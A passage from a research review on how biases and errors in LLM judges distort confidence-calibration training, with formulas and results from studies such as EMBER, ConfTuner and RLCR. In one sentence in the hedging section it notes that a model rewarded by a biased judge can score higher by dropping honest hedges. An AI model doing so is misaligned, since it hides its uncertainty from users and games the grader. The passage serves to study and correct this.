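In this example, A states 80% for confidently worded answers and 60% for hedged ones, while B always states 70%. B's true Brier score is better by 0.01. In the first row of the table, the errors cancel, so B still scores better. In the second row, the formula gives −0.02, so A appears better by 0.01.

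Feng and colleagues also found that which answers a judge misgrades can matter in practice. On one model's answers to TriviaQA questions, a judge's errors led to the wrong choice of confidence method. The researchers then shuffled the errors among answers with the same human verdict, which moved the errors without changing their number or size. Only 8.2% of the shuffles led to the same wrong choice.

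### Preference judging and right-or-wrong grading

Much of the research on style uses pairwise judging, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The results may not apply to confidence labels. A judge that has to pick a winner may decide a close call on style, whereas a judge given the reference answer "Neil Young" can check the answer against that name.

The same judge can give conflicting results when the grading format changes. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-70B's pairwise choices with the scores it gave to single answers on a five-point scale. The two conflicted for 23% of pairs. In some of these pairs, the judge picked a winner even though it had given both answers the same score, so the coarse scale explains part of the conflict. Using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, reduced the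 conflict rate to 15%.

### Fluency and polish

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fluency affects judge models from 2025 and 2026. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, each in different styles. One version had the wide vocabulary and varied phrasing associated with native English writers, and another had the narrower range associated with non-native writers. Both had to be grammatical. Two other versions changed only how confident the paper sounded.

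Six judges scored each version separately from 1 to 10, with no reference to compare it with. The table shows how often each version scored higher than its counterpart, with ties making up the rest:

| Judge | Native style / non-native style | Confident / hedged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% / 14% | 20% / 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% / 21% | 40% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% / 32% | 36% / 27% |
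| Gemma 3 27B | 24% / 19% | 52% / 9% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 19% / 17% | 36% / 10% |
| GLM-4.7 | 37% / 34% | 55% / 19% |

Fluency made almost no difference, and none of the gaps in the middle column is statistically significant. To check whether the rewrites were too similar, the researchers told three of the judges to put substantial weight on linguistic style. Those judges then preferred the native style 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the other, which shows that the rewrites differed enough for a judge to notice.

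This study used only publishable papers, so a judge could still grade clumsy or ungrammatical answers lower. Writing quality should matter even less when the judge only compares a name with a reference, but the study doesn't test that.

### Confident tone

Tone had a much larger effect. All six judges preferred the confident version. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, 21.0% of the papers passed the acceptance threshold only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged version.

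Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score differed by 0.4 points between versions, less than its scores typically varied when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly. A preference this small is easy to miss in a few test gradings, but it adds up over 504 papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also agreed with human reviewers slightly better than they agreed with each other, so good agreement with people doesn't rule out a bias towards confident writing.

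Hedges seem to have caused most of the difference. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, all three judges they tested gave lower scores. Removing phrases that emphasize certainty had a smaller effect, which was significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The hedged papers were unusually cautious, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals, so ordinary hedging may lower grades less. Hedging can also weaken a paper's claims. On an automated check of factual consistency, the hedged versions scored 0.895 out of 1 and the confident versions 0.965, so some of the lower grades may reflect a change in content.

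*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in job interviews, where two Llama judges gave low scores to answers containing phrases such as "I try to". But the answers it quotes are also short and general, and the judges' explanations mention the lack of detail, so tone may not explain the low scores.

### EMBER: hedging when the judge has a reference

None of those judges had a reference answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests how hedging affects judges that do have one. EMBER's question-answering half uses 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and New Bing to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. People had already marked each answer right or wrong.

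GPT-4o made two more versions of every answer without changing its meaning. It inserted a phrase expressing certainty ("I am confident that...") in one and a phrase expressing doubt ("I'm not sure, but...") in the other. The phrases came from lists of the 20 most common expressions of each kind in language-model output, and the more common ones were used more often. The researchers checked the new versions and edited about 2% of them.

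Five judges saw the question, the reference and one version of the answer, and replied only yes or no. The table gives their error rates on GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong:

| Judge | $b$, plain | $b$, certain | $b$, hedged | $a$, plain | $a$, certain | $a$, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.2% | 5.6% | 8.2% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
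| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.4% | 22.1% | 22.6% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 8.8% | 26.3% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

(The paper's main table shows the opposite pattern for GPT-4 Turbo, but it appears to swap the columns for right and wrong answers. The row above follows the paper's separate results for the two question sets.)

Hedges made every judge reject more right answers and accept fewer wrong ones. Adding a hedge changed 19.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts on right answers from correct to incorrect, and 0.4% from incorrect to correct. In this table, expressions of certainty slightly raised $b$ and never raised $a$, so they didn't help an answer. The penalty for hedging in the paper-review study therefore carries over to grading against a reference, but the advantage of sounding confident may not.

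The effect also depends on which model wrote the answers. For New Bing's answers, hedging raised GPT-4o's $b$ from 11.1% to 17.7%, about a third of the increase for GPT-4's answers.

Some of the phrases are poor tests of hedging. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "I don't know" can sound like refusals, and "seems unlikely" can reverse an answer's meaning. These three make up 21% of the hedges in the list, so some of the rejections may be reasonable.

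But people barely reacted to the same kinds of changes. Nine people, in groups of three, each graded 100 answers in a single style. They were 87.3% accurate on the plain and certain versions and 87.0% on the hedged ones. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of a few points, but an effect as large as Llama-3-8B's would very likely have shown up.

EMBER's other half is pairwise, with 823 instructions and one right and one wrong response to each. Comparing the two halves shows why pairwise results are a poor guide to right-or-wrong grading:

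| Judge | Pairwise accuracy lost when only the right response hedges | Accuracy lost on right answers that hedge, with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 16.5 points | 3.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 points | 19.0 points |

A developer choosing between these judges on pairwise evidence would have picked GPT-4o, which was much worse with a reference.

Asking Llama-3-70B to reason before answering increased its loss on right answers from 3.0 to 13.6 points. Warning it that such phrases may be deceiving didn't help either, and the loss was 4.3 points. The instruction to ignore linguistic cues, described earlier, may therefore fail too.

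All five judges are long out of date, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to how a current judge would behave. But the newer judges in the paper-review study still penalized hedging, so the problem may well persist.

### How honest hedging lowers the label

A judge that rejects correct answers because they are hedged can distort confidence training. For example, a model is unsure who wrote a song and answers, "I'm not sure, but I think it was Neil Young." The answer is right, but the judge rejects it because of the hedge, so the label becomes 0. Training then lowers the model's confidence in other answers worded this way. If the judge's verdict also serves as a reward for the answer itself, the model can score higher by dropping the hedge, and users can no longer tell that it was unsure.

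The size of the distortion depends on how often the hedged answers are right. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and the judge has GPT-4o's error rates from the table. The average label is then

$$\text{plain: } 0.6 \times 0.927 + 0.4 \times 0.179 \approx 0.63, \qquad \text{hedged: } 0.6 \times 0.737 + 0.4 \times 0.114 \approx 0.49$$

so adding a hedge to every answer would lower the average label by 14 points without changing how many are right. The next section works out what labels like these do to the trained model's confidence.

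Models hedge more often when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without hedges, so a trained model should state somewhat lower confidence when it hedges. But 36% of the hedged answers were right, and a judge biased against hedging would be more likely to reject them.

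If only 36% of answers were right, GPT-4o's two kinds of error would nearly cancel, and the average label would be 34%. Many individual labels would still be wrong, and too many right answers would have a label of 0. This stricter grading wouldn't apply to most wrong answers, because about three quarters of them contained no hedge.

### Length and cited authority

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested the effect of length by having a language model expand one of two answers without adding content, then checking whether the judge changed its preference. To test the effect of citing an authority, they attached an invented book reference to the worse answer. The length test used 500 mathematics and science questions, and the citation test used 150 examples from preference datasets.

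Ye and colleagues concluded that advanced judges did well overall but still had significant biases in certain tasks. Both tests were pairwise, so they can show that length or a citation changes which answer a judge prefers, but not how often a judge with a reference accepts a wrong answer. Ye and colleagues mostly avoided scoring single answers because judges without a reference are easily swayed by context, which is another reason to supply a reference.

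With a reference, a judge may be much less sensitive to length than the simpler alternatives. Word-overlap scores fall automatically as a right answer gets longer. For the reference "New York City", the answer "New York City" gets an F1 score of 1. "New York City, where Washington took his oath in 1789" contains all three reference words among its ten, so its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 1}{0.3 + 1} \approx 0.46$$

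A judge can recognize that both answers name the same city. The rule that accepts any reply containing the reference answer has the opposite problem and becomes more lenient as replies get longer.

In their final test, Feng and colleagues compared these methods on 384 answers that people had checked for factual accuracy, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. Each method gives a score from 0 to 1, so a perfect one would lose nothing on right answers and give nothing to wrong ones:

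| Method | Average score lost on right answers | Average score given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Contains the reference | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Three judge prompts with references | 0.16–0.20 | 0.03–0.07 |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of length, so it supports the argument only indirectly. A later section covers a study of uncertainty benchmarks that measured length bias directly and found judge models less affected than word-overlap measures.

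Less sensitive doesn't mean immune, as GPT-4o showed in the fire-safety study by rejecting right answers that were more specific than the official ones.

### Visible effort

Sometimes a judge rewards an answer for showing work or knowledge that doesn't answer the question. Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) found an example in *Pass or Fail?*, which tested models on Greek school and university entrance exams. They gave their judge, Gemma-3-27B, the official answer and told it to act as a strict examiner. It scored in steps of 0.25.

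The question asked which word the pronoun σφεῖς refers to in a passage of Ancient Greek. The official answer is ἐπαγγελλόμενοι, meaning people who profess something. Gemma-4-26B answered that the pronoun refers to the concept of knowledge, then explained what Plato says in the passage about education. The judge described the answer as wrong and not focused on the question, but also noted a partly correct understanding of the passage and gave a score of 0.25.

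In a mathematics example, the same judge gave 0 to an answer that stated two wrong numbers and showed no work. Both final answers were wrong, and only the one with an explanation got any credit, but the questions are too different for a fair comparison.

The grading instructions may partly cause these errors. Kyriazi and colleagues print two of their grading rubrics, and both allow 0.25 for an answer that fails overall but gets something right. Partial credit makes sense in an exam, but when the score is used as a confidence label, it teaches the model to state 25% confidence in an answer that has no chance of being right. Kyriazi and colleagues say that such leniency was slight and occasional, but they don't report how often it happened.

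This is another reason to give the judge only the final answer when the label covers only that answer. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) removes models' reasoning before grading short answers so that a long chain of thought can't dwarf the answer, but it doesn't measure how much this helps. Laddha and colleagues found that judges sometimes followed the plausible steps of a wrong solution, which suggests that seeing the reasoning can mislead a judge in mathematics too.

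### Testing a judge with rewritten answers

A developer can measure these effects by grading the same answers written in two styles and comparing $a$ and $b$. People must have already marked the answers right or wrong, so an existing audit set is a good place to start.

1. **Choose one feature.** Test hedging, length and polish separately. If the hedged version is also longer, the result won't show which change mattered.
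2. **Write both versions.** Use the same model and similar instructions for each, because comparing a rewrite with the original would mix the effect of the style with that of being rewritten. For hedging, inserting a phrase is enough.
3. **Check the content.** Have people confirm that both versions make the same claims and deserve the same verdict, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. **Grade each version separately.** Use the same reference, prompt and settings that produced the training labels, and don't show the judge both versions at once.
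5. **Compare the error rates.** Calculate $b$ from the right answers and $a$ from the wrong ones in each style, then count how many verdicts changed in each direction.

Suppose the test has 200 right answers. The judge rejects 14 plain versions and 34 hedged ones, so $b$ rises from 7% to 17%. Hedging turned 24 acceptances into rejections and 4 rejections into acceptances. If these counts are $r$ and $g$, out of $n$ right answers, the increase in $b$ and its approximate 95% margin of error are

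$$\frac{r-g}{n} = 10 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{r+g-\frac{(r-g)^2}{n}} \approx 5 \text{ points}$$

The same formulas work for $a$ when applied to the wrong answers. Some verdicts would change even if the judge graded identical text twice, and regrading one version shows how many. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, whereas a style effect makes one direction more common.

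Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. In one test in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a program replaced words with supposed synonyms and turned "The motor will go on" into "The alarm will go off". The judge correctly rejected the new version, because the reference said that the motor would run. Without a human check, this would count as a false rejection caused by wording. Automated similarity scores may miss such mistakes, especially in a long answer where only one important word has changed.

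If the test finds no difference, the rewrites may have been too mild. The developer can repeat the test after instructing the judge to weigh style, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did. If the error rates still don't change, the test probably can't detect a style effect, so its first result is weak evidence about the judge.

An easier method is to take an ordinary audit set and compare the judge's error rates on answers with and without hedges. This can reveal a large difference, but it can't show that hedging caused it, because models may hedge more on hard questions, and answers to those may also be harder to grade.

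## How judge errors become overconfidence or underconfidence

A model trained on a judge's verdicts learns how often the judge accepts its answers, which can differ from how often they are right. The gap depends on the judge's false-acceptance rate $a$ and false-rejection rate $b$, which a developer can estimate from an audit set. Most judges make both kinds of error, which can leave the same model overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones.

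We derived the formulas and worked examples below ourselves from the definitions of $a$ and $b$, except where we cite a source.

### What the model learns

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to questions that it can't tell apart, and 200 of the answers are right. The judge accepts 10% of wrong answers ($a = 0.10$) and rejects 5% of right ones ($b = 0.05$). It therefore accepts 190 of the 200 right answers and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. The training set ends up with 270 labels of 1, although only 200 answers are right.

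In general, if an answer is right with probability $p$, the judge accepts it with probability

$$q = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.20 and $q$ is 0.27.

A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the probability of the outcome. During training, the outcome is the judge's verdict, so a model trained with the Brier score or the logarithmic loss learns to state $q$, which is 27% here. Damani and colleagues prove this for any proper scoring rule and "an arbitrary binary correctness signal", so their proof applies to a judge's verdicts as well as to whether answers are actually correct.

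Training on the judge's labels pushes the model away from the correct confidence of 20% and toward 27%. Stating 27% instead of 20% lowers the average Brier loss from 0.202 to 0.197 under the judge's labels, but raises it from 0.160 to 0.165 under the true labels.

The formula also limits the range of confidence the model can learn. The learned confidence is $a$ for an answer that is certainly wrong and $1-b$ for one that is certainly right. With this judge, the model's confidence would stay between 10% and 95%.

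Similarly, with graded credit, a judge that scores every answer 0.2 too high trains the model to overstate the credit its answers deserve by 0.2.

### Where overconfidence turns into underconfidence

Subtracting $p$ from $q$ gives the model's error:

$$q - p = a - (a+b)\,p$$

This is positive when $p$ is low and negative when $p$ is high. It is zero at

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Below this crossing point the model becomes overconfident, and above it underconfident. For the judge with $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$, the crossing point is 0.67:

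| True chance of being right | Learned confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 7 points too high |
| 40% | 44% | 4 points too high |
| 67% | 67% | None |
| 90% | 86.5% | 3.5 points too low |
| 100% | 95% | 5 points too low |

A strict judge lowers the crossing point. The judge in the fire-safety study had an $a$ of 0.032 and a $b$ of 0.15, so its crossing point is 0.18. A model trained on its labels would be underconfident about every question it gets right more than 18% of the time. When the true chance of a correct answer is 90%, it would learn to give a confidence of 77%.

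False rejections matter most for questions the model usually gets right, and false acceptances for those it usually gets wrong. An audit that has measured only one of these rates well can therefore still support conclusions about the questions where that rate matters most. If the fire-safety audit covered 200 answers, the false acceptance rate $a$ could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 12%. The crossing point could then be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.44, but the learned confidence at a true chance of 90% would only range from 77% to 78%. At a true chance of 10%, it could range from 9% to 19%. The audit would support the claim that the model is underconfident about easy questions, but it would provide little evidence about hard ones.

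### Why a zero average gap can mislead

If a model is right on a share $\pi$ of all its answers, the gap between its average learned confidence and its accuracy is

$$a(1-\pi) - b\pi$$

The average overconfidence that judge errors add to the confidence labels equals the judge's share of false acceptances minus its share of false rejections. This is also how much the judge overstates the model's accuracy. A negative value means underconfidence and understated accuracy, but a value of zero doesn't mean the confidence is calibrated.

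Suppose two thirds of the questions have a true chance of 90% and the rest have 20%. The model's accuracy is 66.7%. With the first judge's labels, it learns to say 86.5% and 27%, which also average 66.7%. The errors cancel in the average but not in the ECE:

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.035 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.07 \approx 0.047$$

Judge errors do not change the ranking of answers as long as $a+b$ is below 1, because $q$ rises whenever $p$ rises. A model that learns $q$ perfectly therefore has the same AUROC as one that learns $p$, and a developer who reports only AUROC would miss the overconfidence or underconfidence. If $a+b$ equals 1, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the labels contain no information about correctness. If the sum is above 1, the ranking is reversed.

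This result assumes that the model has enough data to learn $q$ exactly. In practice, judge errors also make learning harder. With $a=0.10$ and $b=0.05$, two questions whose true chances differ by 10 points have acceptance rates that differ by only 8.5 points, so the model needs more examples to tell them apart.

### The crossing point and leniency

In the leniency model of Thakur and colleagues, described earlier, $P_c = 1-a-b$ is the probability that a judge gives the correct verdict, and $P_+ = a/(a+b)$ is the probability that it says "correct" the rest of the time. The second fraction is the same as the one for $p^*$, so the crossing point is the leniency parameter itself. Substituting the two parameters into the formula for $q$ gives

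$$q = P_c\,p + (1-P_c)\,P_+$$

so the learned confidence is a weighted average of the true chance and the judge's leniency. The less reliable the judge, the more its leniency counts.

The table applies this to three of the judges that Thakur and colleagues tested, using their fitted parameters, and to the fire-safety judge. It shows what a model would learn if each judge kept the same error rates on the training data:

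| Judge | Crossing point | Learned at 10% | Learned at 50% | Learned at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 0.99 | 40% | 67% | 93% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.69 | 18% | 52% | 87% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.19 | 13% | 40% | 67% |
| Fire-safety judge (GPT-4o) | 0.18 | 11% | 44% | 77% |

Llama-2 70B's labels barely distort confidence in answers that are nearly always right, but they give almost no warning about bad ones. A user who sees "40% confident" might check an answer that should be discarded. JudgeLM's labels cause the opposite problem. A model that is right 90% of the time would report only 67% confidence, so users may ignore many good answers.

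These judges are old, and their fitted values are rough, so the table is better for showing the pattern than for predicting what a current judge would do.

### When the error depends on the wording

So far, each judge has had the same rates $a$ and $b$ for all answers. If these rates depend on how an answer is written, the formula applies to each style separately, and the model can learn a different confidence for each style.

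Suppose the model is right 40% of the time whether its answer is plain or polished, and $b$ is 0.05 for both. If the judge accepts 5% of wrong plain answers but 25% of wrong polished ones, the model learns

$$\text{plain: } 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.4 = 0.41, \qquad \text{polished: } 0.25 + 0.70 \times 0.4 = 0.53$$

The crossing point moves from 0.50 to 0.83, so the model would be overconfident about most of its polished answers. It can also rank answers in the wrong order. A plain answer with a 50% chance of being right would get a learned confidence of 50%, while a polished answer with a 40% chance would get 53%.

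Hedging can push confidence in the other direction. With GPT-4o's error rates from the EMBER benchmark, a model's learned confidence would be:

| True chance of being right | Learned, plain answer | Learned, hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 60% | 63% | 49% |
| 90% | 85% | 67% |

When 30% of hedged answers are correct, the judge's two kinds of error cancel out. When 90% are correct, adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure" would lower the learned confidence by 18 points, even though the answer is just as likely to be right.

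Having the model state its confidence before its answer could reduce this effect, because it can't react to wording it hasn't written yet, although it may still anticipate that wording. But the model would probably lose useful information too. When Li and colleagues made their trained Llama model state its confidence first, its average ECE over five datasets rose from 0.108 to 0.177, and its average AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.643. They attribute the difference to information about certainty that the answer contains.

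### Why more samples don't remove the error

Drawing more answers to a question makes a sampled label less noisy, but the label settles on $q$ rather than $p$. With $n$ independently drawn answers, its mean squared error is

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (q-p)^2$$

For the question with $p=0.20$ and $q=0.27$, the first term shrinks as the sample grows while the second stays the same:

| Answers sampled | Error from sampling | Error from the judge |
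|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 40 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Beyond about 40 answers, the judge contributes more error than sampling does, so a better judge would help more than a bigger sample.

The label on a single question can be off by much more than the judge's average error rates. Suppose a question asks for a full date. The model gives it correctly in six tries out of ten and gives only the year in the other four, which the grading rules count as incorrect. If the judge accepts the bare year every time, the label is 100% instead of 60%. Drawing 3,000 answers would produce the same 100%, because the judge would repeat its mistake on every answer that gives only the year.

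Grading the same answer repeatedly doesn't solve this either. A judge with a 10% false-acceptance rate might have a 10% chance of accepting any wrong answer each time it grades one, in which case the majority verdict of five independent gradings would be wrong on less than 1% of wrong answers. Or it might accept the same 10% of wrong answers every time and reject the rest, in which case the majority verdict would still be wrong on 10% of them. An audit that grades each answer once can't distinguish these cases.

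Errors that repeat are also easier for the model to learn. If the model can't predict which wrong answers will pass, it learns the $q$ given by the average rates. But if the judge reliably accepts bare years, the model can learn to be confident whenever it writes one, even though those answers are always wrong.

### How ConfTuner passes the error on

ConfTuner, the method that Li and colleagues developed, applies the Brier score to the probabilities of confidence tokens. Its loss uses a correctness indicator $y$. If a judge supplies that indicator, then $y$ is 1 with probability $q$. Writing $t_i$ for the probability that the model outputs $i$ percent, the expected loss becomes

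$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} t_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{100}-q\right)^2 + q(1-q)\right]$$

The model can't change the second term in the brackets. It minimizes the rest by putting all its probability on the percentage closest to $q$. Li and colleagues' proof of this assumes only that the label is 0 or 1 with some fixed probability. For the question with $p=0.20$ and $q=0.27$, ConfTuner therefore rewards "27%", however many labels are correct for other kinds of question.

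A coarser scale can hide small judge errors. Li and colleagues trained Llama on percentages but Qwen and Ministral on whole numbers from 0 to 9, which represent steps of about 11 percentage points. On that scale, 0.20 and 0.27 both round to 2, so the judge's error would not change the label. A strict judge that turned 0.90 into 0.77 would still lower the label from 8 to 7. Rounding to the coarser scale also adds errors of up to 5.6 percentage points.

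Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge correctness on HotpotQA, which was also their training set. Llama's ECE of 0.04 there therefore measures its calibration against GPT-4o's verdicts. On TriviaQA, they instead extracted the final answer and compared it with the reference, and Llama's ECE was also 0.04. This is some evidence that Llama had learned more than GPT-4o's grading patterns. But Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.35, and the study can't show how much of that came from the labels.

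They also criticize some earlier methods for having a model judge how confident an answer sounds, because this introduces the judging model's bias. A model that judges correctness can also introduce bias, and using a proper scoring rule does not prevent this.

Plain imitation of "100%" and "0%" labels distorts confidence in a different way, as explained earlier, because the model's most likely output is "100%" whenever $q$ is above one half. With a perfect judge, that happens at $p=0.5$. With an imperfect one, it happens at

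$$p = \frac{0.5-a}{1-a-b}$$

For the judge with $a=0.10$ and $b=0.05$, the label switches to certain at a true accuracy of 0.47, so few questions are affected. With Llama-2 70B as the judge, it switches at 0.25, so the model would express certainty about answers that are right only about a quarter of the time.

### How RLCR passes the error on

RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a high reward. The model writes an answer and a confidence $c$. If $z$ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the reward is

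$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

Damani and colleagues designed the reward so that the model gains by giving its best answer and stating a calibrated confidence in it. An answer given with 90% confidence receives a reward of 0.99 if it is accepted and -0.81 if it is rejected.

With a judge's verdict as $z$, the expected reward is highest at $c=q$, where it equals

$$q - q(1-q) = q^2$$

When a judge scores answers during reinforcement learning, its errors affect both which answers the model learns to give and how much confidence it states. In the earlier example, the polished answer earns a higher expected reward than the plain one (0.28 versus 0.25), even though it is less likely to be right (40% versus 50%).

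Damani and colleagues trained without a judge. They graded answers by exact string matching for HotpotQA and with a program called math-verify for mathematics, and used a Llama-3.1-8B judge only to evaluate the trained model on some of the other datasets. On HotpotQA, ordinary training that rewarded only correctness gave an ECE of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%. RLCR lowered the ECE to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1%.

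Exact matching also makes errors, mostly false rejections. If $a$ is zero, the formula reduces to $q=(1-b)p$ and the model becomes underconfident about every question it can get right. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues mentioned earlier, exact matching rejected 48 of 115 right answers. At that rate, a model that was right 80% of the time would learn to give a confidence of 47%. The rate was probably much lower in RLCR, since training also rewarded the model for writing answers that matched the references. But Damani and colleagues also used exact matching to measure the ECE of 0.03, so we can't tell from that figure how much underconfidence remained.

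They found that grading errors could make training unstable in mathematics, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. This left 15,000 training problems.

### When the reward rule is to blame

Judge errors are only one cause of miscalibration. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates the evaluator, which decides whether an answer is correct, from the rule that turns its verdict and the model's confidence into a reward. The paper shows that proper scoring rules can penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally, even though they all give the highest expected reward to the same confidence level.

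Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being accepted. Under RLCR's reward rule, stating either 70% or 30% instead of 50% lowers the model's expected reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues' Brier-log hybrid gives a reward of $c$ for a correct answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for an incorrect one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. Its expected reward is also highest at 50%, but stating 70% lowers it by 0.055, while stating 30% lowers it by only 0.032. A model that hasn't learned the exact probability therefore loses less under the hybrid by guessing too low than by guessing too high.

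In their experiments, rules that favored one direction tended to produce models that erred in that direction, relative to the other rules. So a model can be underconfident even if the judge wasn't strict. The developer should compare the direction and size of the miscalibration with those predicted from the audited $a$ and $b$. If the formula predicts an error of 2 points and the model is off by 20, the cause is probably something else, such as the reward rule, too little training, or a change in the type of question.

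### Testing the formula with wrong labels

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) deliberately corrupted training labels and measured the effect on a model's confidence. Their model, Laya, reads a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a support request, and gives each option a probability. A language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test items.

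Khan and Misri replaced 10%, 20% or 40% of the training labels with another option chosen at random, but left the test labels unchanged. In another run, they replaced 20% of the labels with the option that models trained on the unaltered labels most often confused with the correct one.

The last column below shows the formula's predictions for these runs, calculated from the measured accuracy and the error rates $a$ and $b$. If the model picks the right option, a corrupted label marks it wrong, so $b$ equals the share of corrupted labels. If the model picks a wrong option, a corrupted label may match that option and mark it correct. With three options this happens half the time, so $a$ is half of $b$. For the confusable labels, the calculation assumes that the model's mistakes always match the corrupted label, which makes $a$ equal to $b$.

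| Corrupted labels | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 7.0% | +6.6 points | 0 |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 6.4% | −4.6 points | −8 |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 13.1% | −12.3 points | −15 |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 24.4% | −24.3 points | −27 |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | 8.9% | −7.2 points | −12 |

The predictions have the right direction in every corrupted run and are within about 5 points of the measured gap. The model is always somewhat more confident than predicted, as expected, since it was already overconfident with clean labels. About 60% of the test items had three options. For questions with twelve options, the three predictions for random corruption would be about −9, −16 and −30 points.

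With 10% of the labels corrupted, accuracy was almost unchanged and ECE was slightly better than with clean labels, but the model had gone from overconfident to underconfident. ECE doesn't show this change because it uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so developers should also report mean confidence minus accuracy.

Wrong labels affect accuracy less than confidence because the right option can stay the most likely one even after it has lost much of its probability. If a model is certain of its answers and 40% of the labels for those answers are wrong, training lowers its confidence to 60%, but it still picks the same options.

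At the same rate, confusable labels reduced accuracy more than random ones but caused milder underconfidence. The formula predicts the milder underconfidence, because wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes raise $a$ and partly offset the false rejections. Such labels are also closer to what a judge with systematic errors produces. When a second language model relabeled the test items, its labels differed from the originals on 3.5% of them. In 16 of the 33 cases where the labels differed over which option to choose, the second model picked the same confusable option that Khan and Misri had used. Laya was wrong on 39.9% of the items where the labels differed and 12.2% of the rest, so label errors may be concentrated on the questions where the model most needs good labels.

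The study has several weaknesses as a test of the formula. Each corrupted condition has only one run, while the clean figures average four. Khan and Misri trained the model on corrupted labels and then used more corrupted labels to rescale its probabilities. Either step could have lowered confidence, and both should push it towards $q$, so the study can't show whether training alone would have been enough. Laya is also a classifier that assigns probabilities to fixed options, and a model that states its confidence in words may learn less precisely. In every run $b$ was at least as high as $a$, which resembles a strict judge, so the study doesn't test the prediction that a lenient judge causes overconfidence.

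### What wrong labels do to a confidence threshold

Label errors can also matter when a developer uses confidence to decide which claims to show. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) tested this with models that describe images. The method splits each description into claims, asks the model whether each claim is true, and keeps only those whose probability of "Yes" is above a threshold. It uses 400 labeled responses to choose the lowest threshold that keeps the average share of wrong claims under a limit, with a safety margin. If no claim passes, the system abstains.

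Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped some of these labels at random, chose a new threshold, and checked the results against the original test labels. They repeated this 20 times at each noise level and averaged the results:

| Labels flipped | Threshold | Wrong claims, by original labels | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.940 | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.1% | 67.8% |
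| 15% | 0.964 | Under 0.1% | 77.1% |

When 15% of the labels were flipped, the system abstained on about three quarters of the images, but almost all the claims it did show were correct.

The errors went in this direction because random flips make $a$ and $b$ equal, which puts the formula's crossing point at 0.5. The high-scoring claims are right far more often than that, so the flipped labels understate their accuracy. Even if every claim that passed the threshold were right, about 15% would be labeled wrong. Abstentions count as zero errors, so the procedure could meet its limit only by abstaining on most images.

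A lenient judge could have the opposite effect. If it labeled wrong claims as right, a low threshold would look safe, and the system would show users more errors than the developer intended. Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that systematic label errors could make the threshold too permissive, but they tested only random flips. Those flips made the system more cautious, a result that shouldn't be extended to a judge that tends to accept answers.

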